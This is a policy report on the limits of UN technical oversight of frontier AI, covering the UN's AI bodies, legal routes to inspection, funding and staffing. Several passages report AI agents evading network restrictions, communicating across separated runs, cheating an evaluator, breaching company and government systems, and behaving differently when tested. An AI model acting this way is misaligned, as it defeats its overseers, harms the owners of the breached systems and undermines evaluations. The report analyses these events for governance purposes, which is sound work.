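# The limits of UN technical oversight of AI, and what international AI bodies can do when states and firms hold the information

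## What overseeing an AI developer requires and what the UN has today

Technical oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone other than the developer checks, from evidence, what a system can do and whether the developer follows the rules that apply to it. Outside bodies have long checked the makers of medicines and aircraft. In AI, the institutions that could do this "remain embryonic", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel", 2026), a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations (UN) appointed to assess the technology. There is even less at the international level, where the UN has several bodies that study or discuss AI but none that may enter a laboratory, test an unreleased model or demand a document from a firm.

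The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a data centre full of specialised chips runs huge amounts of text, images and code through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts such material well. Further training by trial and error shapes how it follows instructions and carries out tasks. Engineers measure the computing work, or compute, by counting individual arithmetic operations. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Engineers don't program its abilities directly, so even the firm that trained it (a frontier developer, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT) has to test it to find out what it can do.

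### Where the facts are

An overseer needs information about a developer's evaluations, model weights, incidents and internal use of models, all of which originates inside the firm. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, on their own machines, often before anyone outside knows the model exists. The weights of a proprietary model stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. Incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, leave traces in logs that the firm's engineers read. A firm can also use a model internally, for instance to write its own software, without releasing it.

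Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. But the developer still decides what to publish about training and its own test results, and it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after releasing the weights.

A breach in 2026 gives an idea of what outsiders can miss at an AI developer. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) got round network restrictions during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI. They also communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This account comes from the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which relies on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation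 by the evaluation organisation METR and wider research. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, no second company would have had a breach to report.

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that the other needs and cannot observe. The Panel applies the term to safety testing, where government experts see mostly the data that developers choose to share. The developer's home state also controls access, because the developer must obey its law. That state can order the firm to open a model to the state's own testers and can forbid the firm to show it to foreigners.

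Very few states hold that position. According to the Panel's July 2026 report, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and all others produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. The cluster figures leave out clusters that their owners keep secret, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". Concentration is greater at the frontier. The two countries made about 88% of the notable models, but the Panel credits their companies with almost all of the leading general-purpose ones.

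An international overseer needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms and two governments, far fewer parties than the UN's 193 members. But if either government refuses, no majority in the General Assembly can substitute for its cooperation.

### Five steps and an invented rule

Suppose states agreed that outsiders must test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its developer releases it. This rule is invented for illustration. A developer with 30,000 chips, each performing an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 96 days.

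A body that had to apply the rule would face five steps.

1. Authority. Somebody needs the legal power to make the developer hand over the model and wait for the result. An international body has only the tasks and powers that states have formally given it, its mandate, and a firm answers to the law of its home state. So either the home state passes the duty on to its firms, or the body has no hold on them.

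2. Staff. The body needs people who can design evaluations, run them on large machines and notice when a result looks wrong. They are scarce. Even in advanced economies, the Panel reports, most governments lack the technical staff to understand how fast the technology is changing.

3. Information. Before any test, the overseer must learn that the model exists and that its training crossed the line. The count of operations sits in the developer's records. A firm that declares 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the rule, and an overseer with nothing but that declaration cannot tell whether it is true.

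4. Testing. The testers need access to the model, time with it, and tests that measure the danger in question. This is harder than it sounds, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The invented rule is also silent on what should happen if the model does badly.

5. Verification. This means checking by evidence, beyond the party's own word, that it keeps the rule. Is the model that the public gets the same one that the testers saw? Has the developer trained another above the line and kept quiet about it? A firm could also comply to the letter by never releasing a model and using it internally for years.

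The steps depend on each other, but not strictly. Researchers can test an open-weight model without any legal power, and a firm may volunteer information that no one could force it to disclose. Voluntary access lasts only as long as the firm and its home state want it to, so it is least dependable when the facts are bad for them.

### The UN's bodies for AI

Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established two of the UN's bodies for AI, the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

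The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. The current members serve until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026), and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests throughout their terms, which matters because some of them come from the private sector.

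The Panel's task is to produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The restriction to existing research largely determines what it can do about oversight, because it works from evidence others have produced and the resolution gives it no way to demand more. It may consult outside experts informally, so an engineer at a frontier developer could talk to it if the employer does not object. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs. On the 10^26 rule, it could set out the evidence on whether testing before release catches dangerous abilities, but it could not recommend that states adopt the rule.

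Within those limits, the Panel is fairly independent. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its secretariat, which the UN assembles from existing offices, does not direct the science, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke sees a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible.

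The first thematic brief, on the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, came out on 21 September 2026 and made no recommendations, but it still drew sharp criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a failure of alignment, which means getting a model's goals to match human intentions. In their view, the system did what its makers had built it to do, because the makers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the norms weak, which led to harmful shortcuts. They would look to the company's legal liability before any technical fix.

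The charge is only partly fair. The Panel's press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, and presents misaligned goals as an additional, graver concern. But deciding how much the company is to blame would require knowing who set up the test environment, what warnings they had, and why they went ahead. The Panel can ask for this information, but nobody has to provide it.

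The General Assembly also confined both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Panel reads this as excluding military AI and autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies where they concern the military domain. This limit is awkward for general-purpose models because it depends on how a model is used. A hospital and a defence ministry can use the same weights, but the Panel may assess only the hospital's use.

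The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, firms, researchers and civil society, held for up to two days and alternating between Geneva and New York. Participants hear and discuss the Panel's annual report, and the two Co-Chairs then write a summary. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with industry and civil society. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, so the figure of 193 probably refers to the states that could attend. UN officials want the Dialogue to complement existing initiatives rather than centralise governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first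 Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

The Dialogue's second session will be in New York in May 2027. Its Co-Chairs must also hold consultations among governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first committed to the Panel and the Dialogue. At that review, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms. The review is the next scheduled occasion for states to widen either mandate or let it lapse.

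The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is the administrative centre for this work. According to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the office replaced an earlier envoy's office on 1 January 2025, and one of its main tasks is to follow up on the Compact. Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill heads it. The office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, helps run the Dialogue and describes itself on the UN ODET homepage as the "system-wide focal point" for digital technology.

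Three other UN bodies deal with AI as part of wider work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards and hosts the AI for Good summit, and the first Dialogue met alongside that summit. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess their readiness to apply the recommendation on the ethics of AI that its members adopted in 2021. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies arms control, including the military uses of AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot address.

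Set against the five steps, the bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Authority over developers | Staff | Information | Testing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | None; may assess and report | 40 experts and a secretariat from existing UN offices | Existing research and voluntary disclosures | Outside its task | None |
| Global Dialogue | None; may discuss | Joint secretariat of four UN entities | Whatever participants choose to tell | None | None |
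| ODET | None; may convene and coordinate | Administrative and policy staff | Whatever governments and firms choose to tell | None | None |
| ITU, UNESCO, UNIDIR | None | Specialists in standards, ethics and disarmament | Public sources, members and voluntary partners | No right to test a developer's model | None over developers |

If a developer finished a model above the 10^26-operation threshold tomorrow and released it untested, the Panel could write a brief about it from whatever the firm and outside researchers had published. Ministers could discuss the brief in New York, but no UN body could have delayed the release or could find out how many operations the training took.

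In September 2026, alongside the General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres highlighted its call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the two countries' call, as Head Topics reported in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

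At that summit, in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the wording of The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These requests address the testing and information steps, but not authority. Gill had said beforehand, according to the Head Topics account, that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation and would give countries a structure for building their own safety infrastructure. Oversight under such a framework would depend on the consent of each firm and each home state. For now, the request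 is that states begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

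## Getting the legal power to inspect

On 24 November 2026, the day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres took his request to the Security Council. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and he wanted the companies that build them to be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His models were aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. But the inspectors of aircraft factories and drug plants usually work for national regulators and get their authority from national law.

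The UN has no law that lets it inspect firms. Its Charter is a treaty between states, and it does not oblige a firm to answer a letter from the Secretary-General. Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except where the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Licensing a software company is clearly a domestic matter, at least until the software causes harm in other countries.

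Under the hypothetical 10^26-operation rule, international inspectors could delay a release in California only if the United States had accepted an international duty to admit them and written it into national law. States could create that duty through the Security Council or a new treaty, and they could try to build on a General Assembly resolution or an existing agency. Access under a contract with the developer would not require an international duty.

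### A General Assembly resolution

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations to states. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN itself, such as its budget and the creation of new bodies. A large enough majority could set up an AI inspection office, pay for it and instruct it to ask developers for their models. The developers could refuse, and their home states could back them without breaking any obligation. Opposition would be more visible after the vote than during it, as letters went unanswered and visits were never scheduled.

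The Panel's history suggests what a majority in the Assembly can achieve. The Assembly created the Panel without a vote, partly because the text left much open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the Panel, wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the negotiators settled for a vague resolution. That consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did US allies in Europe and Asia. The US delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

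The US vote could not stop the Panel, which needs no American permission to read published research. An inspection office would need American models.

Resolutions can still help, because states may later copy their wording into treaties and national laws. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points to General Assembly resolutions stressing that international law applies to military uses of AI. In 2024 the British diplomat Kariuki credited the United States with leadership that included the first Assembly resolution on AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control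 of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). That shift followed one change of administration, and US policy could change again, in either direction, during the years a treaty takes to negotiate.

### A binding decision of the Security Council

The Security Council can oblige all UN members to act, even those that object. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it first determines that something threatens international peace (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions (Article 41), which every member must carry out (Article 25).

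In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the UN Security Council used this power to reach private actors through national law. It required all states to adopt laws that stop non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make its developers admit inspectors before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Council can also create an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq's weapons in 1991. Such a resolution would need no ratification and could take effect within days, faster than any other route to as much access.

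The obstacle is the veto. A substantive Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but this rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an inspection of its own firms.

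US and Chinese companies make almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so their governments can veto the use of the Council's strongest power on the main companies to be inspected. The Council could in principle impose inspectors on a developer in Brazil or South Korea, but not on one in San Francisco or Hangzhou without the consent of Washington or Beijing. The threat of a veto would also protect a US firm's data centre in a friendly third country. The Stimson Center remarked of the Council's 2025 debate on AI that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Members can't easily remove the veto, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

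Vetoes are on the public record, and since 2022 a standing rule has required the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of each one. More often, though, a permanent member signals that it would veto a draft, and the sponsors never submit it. An absence of vetoes on AI would therefore be weak evidence that the permanent members agree.

The veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions, so one permanent member cannot keep a subject off the agenda. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that the Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the United Nations, the organisers of the Council's September 2025 debate asked members to consider the role it might play under the Charter. The permanent members gave their clearest answers a year later.

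### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and convened ministers to discuss AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the first Council meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

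France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. The argument matters legally as well as politically, because the Council can use Chapter VII only if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired, compared the moment with the start of the atomic age, when states also had to regulate a technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

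Events that day lent the French case some support. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June and reached both public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Such unauthorised access falls far short of a threat to peace, but the Council has wide discretion over what counts as one, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. If a member could show that an AI system had helped someone make a pathogen, there would be little doubt about the legal argument, but a permanent member could still veto action.

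The firms attended voluntarily, because the Security Council may invite a company's chief executive but has no power to summon one. Before the meeting, Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two Chinese developers were expected to brief members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) names four briefers: Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, and the heads of three US companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

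Altman, Amodei and Delangue came close to asking for oversight. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Delangue suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Only US law can make that sharing mandatory for a US developer, and the US government's representative spoke against new global structures at the same meeting.

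dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Kratsios as telling the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He objected on grounds of sovereignty that a global regulator would be unelected, unlike the people who make Americans' laws. The Indian Express also quotes him as saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". The state of the UN's technical staff gives this argument some support. He proposed instead that each country build its own expertise and that the UN help governments share good practice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he pointed to US work with frontier developers on testing and to clearinghouses for fixing cyber vulnerabilities.

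The innovation argument is that a rule written for today's models could delay useful future ones. A treaty threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would be hard to change once dozens of parliaments had ratified it, even if better training methods made it meaningless. There is also a security argument, which may be harder to answer. An international inspectorate recruits from many countries, and an inspector who can examine a model's weights may be able to copy them. A government that sees itself in a race with China, as President Trump described it the day before, has reason to fear that inspection would let China obtain those weights.

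The US position is weakest in its advice to other governments. Kratsios told them to legislate for their own people, as the United States does for its own. Australia can regulate what companies sell in Australia, but it can't order a test inside OpenAI before an agent escapes. If a country has no frontier developer, another country's law governs access to the most important facts.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to have a much larger role. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for the UN to be the main channel of global AI governance, for developing countries to have a greater voice, and for states to align their rules and technical standards and agree on a framework with broad consensus. He also presented the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join.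 According to dpa-AFX, he said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

The best argument for this position is that a few rich countries and companies will otherwise set rules for a technology that affects everyone, and competing blocs will produce incompatible standards. The position also serves China's interests. Fu attacked exclusive technology "cliques" in September, and in a second Council debate in November he warned against stretching the idea of national security and erecting technological barriers, according to El Balad's *الصين*. These are familiar complaints about US policy. None of his reported proposals would admit a foreign inspector to a Chinese laboratory. Because China can rely on the United States to block anything stronger, it risks little by supporting the UN, and its willingness to accept inspection remains untested.

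The other permanent members divided along similar lines. Britain's foreign secretary wanted rigorous testing and wanted governments to be able to see what developers do. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that dialogue must rest on consensus among governments, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting ended with no international agreement. Judging by what the five said, the US would probably veto a draft that imposed inspections, and Russia might too.

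### A new treaty

States that want more than a recommendation but cannot get a Security Council decision can write a treaty. The treaty can grant any access the parties agree to, including tests of unreleased models and visits to data centres. Each party then uses national law to require its firms to provide that access. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private chemical plants in this way.

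A treaty binds only the states that join it. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block it even if the president has signed it. A president can conclude some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can drop them more easily than a treaty.

The negotiators would also have to decide which states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Requiring the United States and China would give each something like a veto, but if neither is required, the treaty may take effect with many members and almost no frontier models to inspect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, and the United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified. An AI treaty could likewise be signed and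 then remain out of force for decades.

In his November speech to the Council, Guterres called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but not for one on frontier models.

### An existing agency

Giving the work to an established agency would save the years needed to create offices, budgets and legal immunities. An agency can often take on studies or technical standards by an ordinary decision of its members. For example, the ITU could develop a common method for testing models. But compulsory inspection would normally require the members to amend the agency's founding treaty or conclude a new one.

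International bodies have different rules for amending their founding treaties. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds have accepted it, though a member that disagrees may leave. Even if an amendment allowed the agency to inspect AI developers, it would probably still need agreements with the states whose developers it wanted to visit, as it does for nuclear inspections.

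The World Health Organization (WHO) has a quicker procedure. Its assembly can adopt certain regulations that bind every member that doesn't reject them within a set time. This puts the burden on states that object, but they can still opt out, as the United States did in July 2025 when it rejected the WHO's amended health regulations.

An amendment can also stall without a written rejection. IAEA members approved enlarging the agency's governing board in 1999, but 25 years later too few of them had accepted the change for it to take effect.

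Rivalry between UN agencies could cause trouble even before governments vote. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UN entities that compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the others' expense. During the negotiations on the Panel, states declined to give its secretariat to ODET alone. An inspectorate split between agencies would have trouble protecting confidential models, because each additional office would give more people access to them.

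### A contract with a developer

The UN can make contracts and regularly buys goods and services from companies. A developer could agree by contract to give an international body early access to each new model, time to test it, and staff to answer questions. No parliament would need to ratify the contract. In principle, the access could go deeper than most governments would grant by treaty, and it could begin within weeks.

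The leading AI developers have committed to giving governments visibility into their work, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the minister urged both sides to follow through. Unlike the UN, governments can back such an offer with national law if the companies lose interest.

A contract also binds only the firm that signs it. If three developers accept a 30-day test before release and a fourth refuses, the three lose a month to their competitor with each release and have a reason to let the arrangement lapse. A firm's home state could use export controls or secrecy law to stop it from showing a model to foreigners. If a developer broke its promise, the usual remedy would be arbitration and perhaps damages, long after the model's release.

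Obstruction is hardest to see when access depends on contracts. A confidential contract can expire without the public knowing, or the developer can supply an older version of the model, shorten the test period and blame a busy release schedule. A body that relied on contracts would need the right to publish what access it requested and what it received, and would have to obtain that right before the first disagreement.

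### What consent is worth

The home state can withhold its cooperation on any of these routes, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. This limits oversight by consent but does not necessarily make it worthless.

A government may consent to inspections years before they are needed in its own country. It may join a treaty because it wants to see into its rival's laboratories, but later a firm at home may build the dangerous model. By then the duty to admit inspectors is already law, so the firm can't lawfully turn them away, and officials have procedures to follow. The government can still change course, but other states will notice if it does.

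How much time this provides depends on the exit clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Three months is very short for AI. The training run in the invented example took about 96 days, so the developer's home state could give notice on the day the run began and leave the treaty shortly before the run ended. A one-year notice period would cover almost four such runs, but a determined state could still leave. The United States gave the WHO a year's notice in January 2025 and left on schedule.

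A state can also remain in the treaty and obstruct inspections. It can delay visas, dispute the inspectors' credentials or plead national security. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, and an AI treaty would probably attract similar reservations. A refusal gives the other parties some information, but it doesn't prove that the state has broken the rules, because a government that complies also has secrets to protect. The other parties would learn more if the treaty listed the permitted grounds for refusal and required an alternative, such as a test by inspectors from a country that both sides trust.

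A more serious difficulty is getting states to sign at all. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". A government that believes this expects to reveal more through mutual inspection than it would learn, so it has little reason to agree. It would have more reason if it feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory as much as it fears losing the lead. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the two governments reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents in September. The agreement is a small sign of a shared concern about accidents, but they made it outside the UN.

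## Paying for and recruiting technical staff

Even with a mandate, an international testing body would need money that arrives on time and engineers who could earn much more elsewhere. The UN is short of both, and during 2026 it cut thousands of posts and came close to running out of cash. The United States, which owes the UN more than any other state does, is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

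### Dues and donations

Assessed contributions are the UN's compulsory dues. The General Assembly approves a budget and bills each state according to its capacity to pay. The United States has the largest share of the regular budget, at 22%, followed by China at about 20%. Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments, foundations or firms, usually for a purpose that the donor chooses. The regular budget covers political, humanitarian, disarmament and economic work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN chief proposes slashing 2026 budget by US$577mil, cutting 18% of jobs* (2025). Most UN agencies, funds and programmes, however, rely on voluntary contributions.

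Assessed contributions look much safer than donations for a testing body, because members are obliged to pay them and donors can stop giving. But the penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that falls two full years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, though a permanent member would keep its Security Council veto.

The regular budget is also shrinking. Guterres first asked for $3.715 billion for 2026, then lowered his request to $3.238 billion, with 11,594 posts, 18.8% fewer than in 2025 (UN News, 2025). The Assembly's budget committee approved $3.45 billion (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*). For 2027, Guterres has proposed a core budget of $3.302 billion and 11,150 posts. *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget* (Babs-Kufeji, 2026) reports that the core figure is $40.8 million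 below its 2026 equivalent and that major construction projects bring the total to $3.408 billion.

These cuts are part of UN80, the reform programme that Guterres launched in the UN's 80th year. By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*.

A smaller budget doesn't help if members don't pay it. On 1 December 2025 they owed $1.586 billion, of which $709 million dated from 2024, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget would have no cash after August unless members paid more of their dues. He expected the United States to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it made no new payments, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

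Part of the trouble came from a 75-year-old rule that made the UN credit members with money it had never received. If the budget was $100 and members paid only $80, the UN could spend only $80, but the rule treated the missing $20 as unspent and credited it to the members, including those in arrears. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only unspent funds it holds in cash. Xinhua reports that without the change, the regular budget would have lost $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan compared the UN to a boat that could now reach the coast for repair but wasn't necessarily strong enough to keep sailing.

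A cash crisis of this kind would quickly disrupt a testing team's work. The team would have monthly bills for computing and secure premises, and a developer that offers a model for three weeks in September won't keep it available until dues arrive in December. The United States, as the largest contributor, could also restrict the team's funding by paying late, without voting against it. The US share of a $25 million programme is only $5.5 million, but US arrears reduce the cash available for everything the UN does. A fund that states pay into several years ahead, and that the UN cannot use for other payrolls, would remove most of this risk, and donors could set one up without the United States.

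### Posts, pay and time to hire

The UN Charter requires the organization to hire first for "efficiency, competence, and integrity" and also to recruit as widely as possible across the world. The Secretariat calculates a desirable range of posts for each state, based mostly on its membership and its share of the budget, and slightly on its population. According to allAfrica, 26 states were underrepresented in August 2026, down from 28 two years earlier.

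This rule benefits a testing team because a minister in Brasília or Beijing has more reason to believe a result if the team was not entirely American and British. But people who have tested frontier models work mostly in a handful of cities, and a firm preference for candidates from underrepresented states would shrink an already small pool. UN80 makes recruiting harder still by moving posts to cheaper duty stations, including Nairobi, where few frontier engineers now live. Babs-Kufeji reports that the 2027 proposal contains 44 more relocations, with the largest share going to Nairobi.

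UN professional salaries follow the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations and ties them to the best-paid national civil service, in practice long the US federal service. Base pay is the same everywhere, with an adjustment for local living costs. The UN has no separate scale for people who can test large AI models. A mid-career specialist in New York, at grade P-4, takes home very roughly $150,000 a year, usually free of income tax. Someone paying tax in New York would need to earn about $215,000 to keep as much.

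In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs at $315,000 to $560,000 before tax, plus shares. Those salaries are about 1.5 to 2.5 times the taxable equivalent of the UN salary, and the shares can be worth more than the salary.

A P-4 officer in New York earns at least as much as many researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), though New York is an expensive place to live. UK AISI's advertisements in the same period offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000 at the upper end) before tax, and even that required a special allowance on top of ordinary civil-service pay. Yet the institute had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025, some from senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

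Pay therefore can't be the whole explanation for the UN's lack of technical staff. UK AISI could offer researchers the chance to test models before their public release, which almost no other government body could. It also had a yearly budget of about £66 million (about $88 million) and access to large public computers. NDTV Profit describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The UN can't offer recruits early access to models. If states secured that access for a UN team, hiring would probably become easier even at current pay.

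Higher pay would still help with the people who are hardest to replace, such as engineers skilled at bringing out a model's capabilities in tests. But the UN's experience requirements may exclude more of them than its salaries do. A P-4 post normally requires seven years of relevant work. Testing frontier models has been a job for only a few years, and some of the best testers are in their twenties. A recruiter could offer them a lower grade with lower pay, or interpret "relevant" more broadly.

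Hiring is also slow. The Secretariat has long aimed to select a candidate within 120 days of advertising a post, but it has repeatedly missed that target. The chosen candidate must then give notice and move. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the faster rate, that length would double in about the 120 days the Secretariat allows for selecting a candidate.

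The current cuts make this a bad time to start hiring technical staff. The Secretariat has moved existing staff into vacant positions to soften the effect of the lost posts, which is a decent way to treat them. But a payroll officer whose post was cut cannot fill a vacancy for someone who builds tests of AI hacking ability. New technical posts would need protection from such transfers, and other departments that had just lost people would resent that protection.

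### How the Panel gets its work done

The Panel is the closest thing the UN has to a technical AI staff, and it relies almost entirely on time borrowed from experts. In the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, firms and foundations to donate. When Guterres announced his 40 candidates in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that there were no existing resources. According to the UN transcript, he replied that he was sure there would be many possibilities of finding funding.

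The members first met in March and published their preliminary report in July. In those three months they held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the members had split into seven working groups and that most of them attended two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He credited the in-person meeting, in Madrid, with getting the report done on time, and asked the delegates to keep paying for such retreats.

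The Panel's July 2026 report lists 21 people who supported the work. Nine, including the office's head, are from ODET, the UN's digital office, and their listed duties are coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three are drafters and editors from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. The other nine are rapporteurs from the ITU, UNESCO, the human rights office, the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department. The list includes no engineers or testers, which is consistent with the Panel's role of reviewing existing research.

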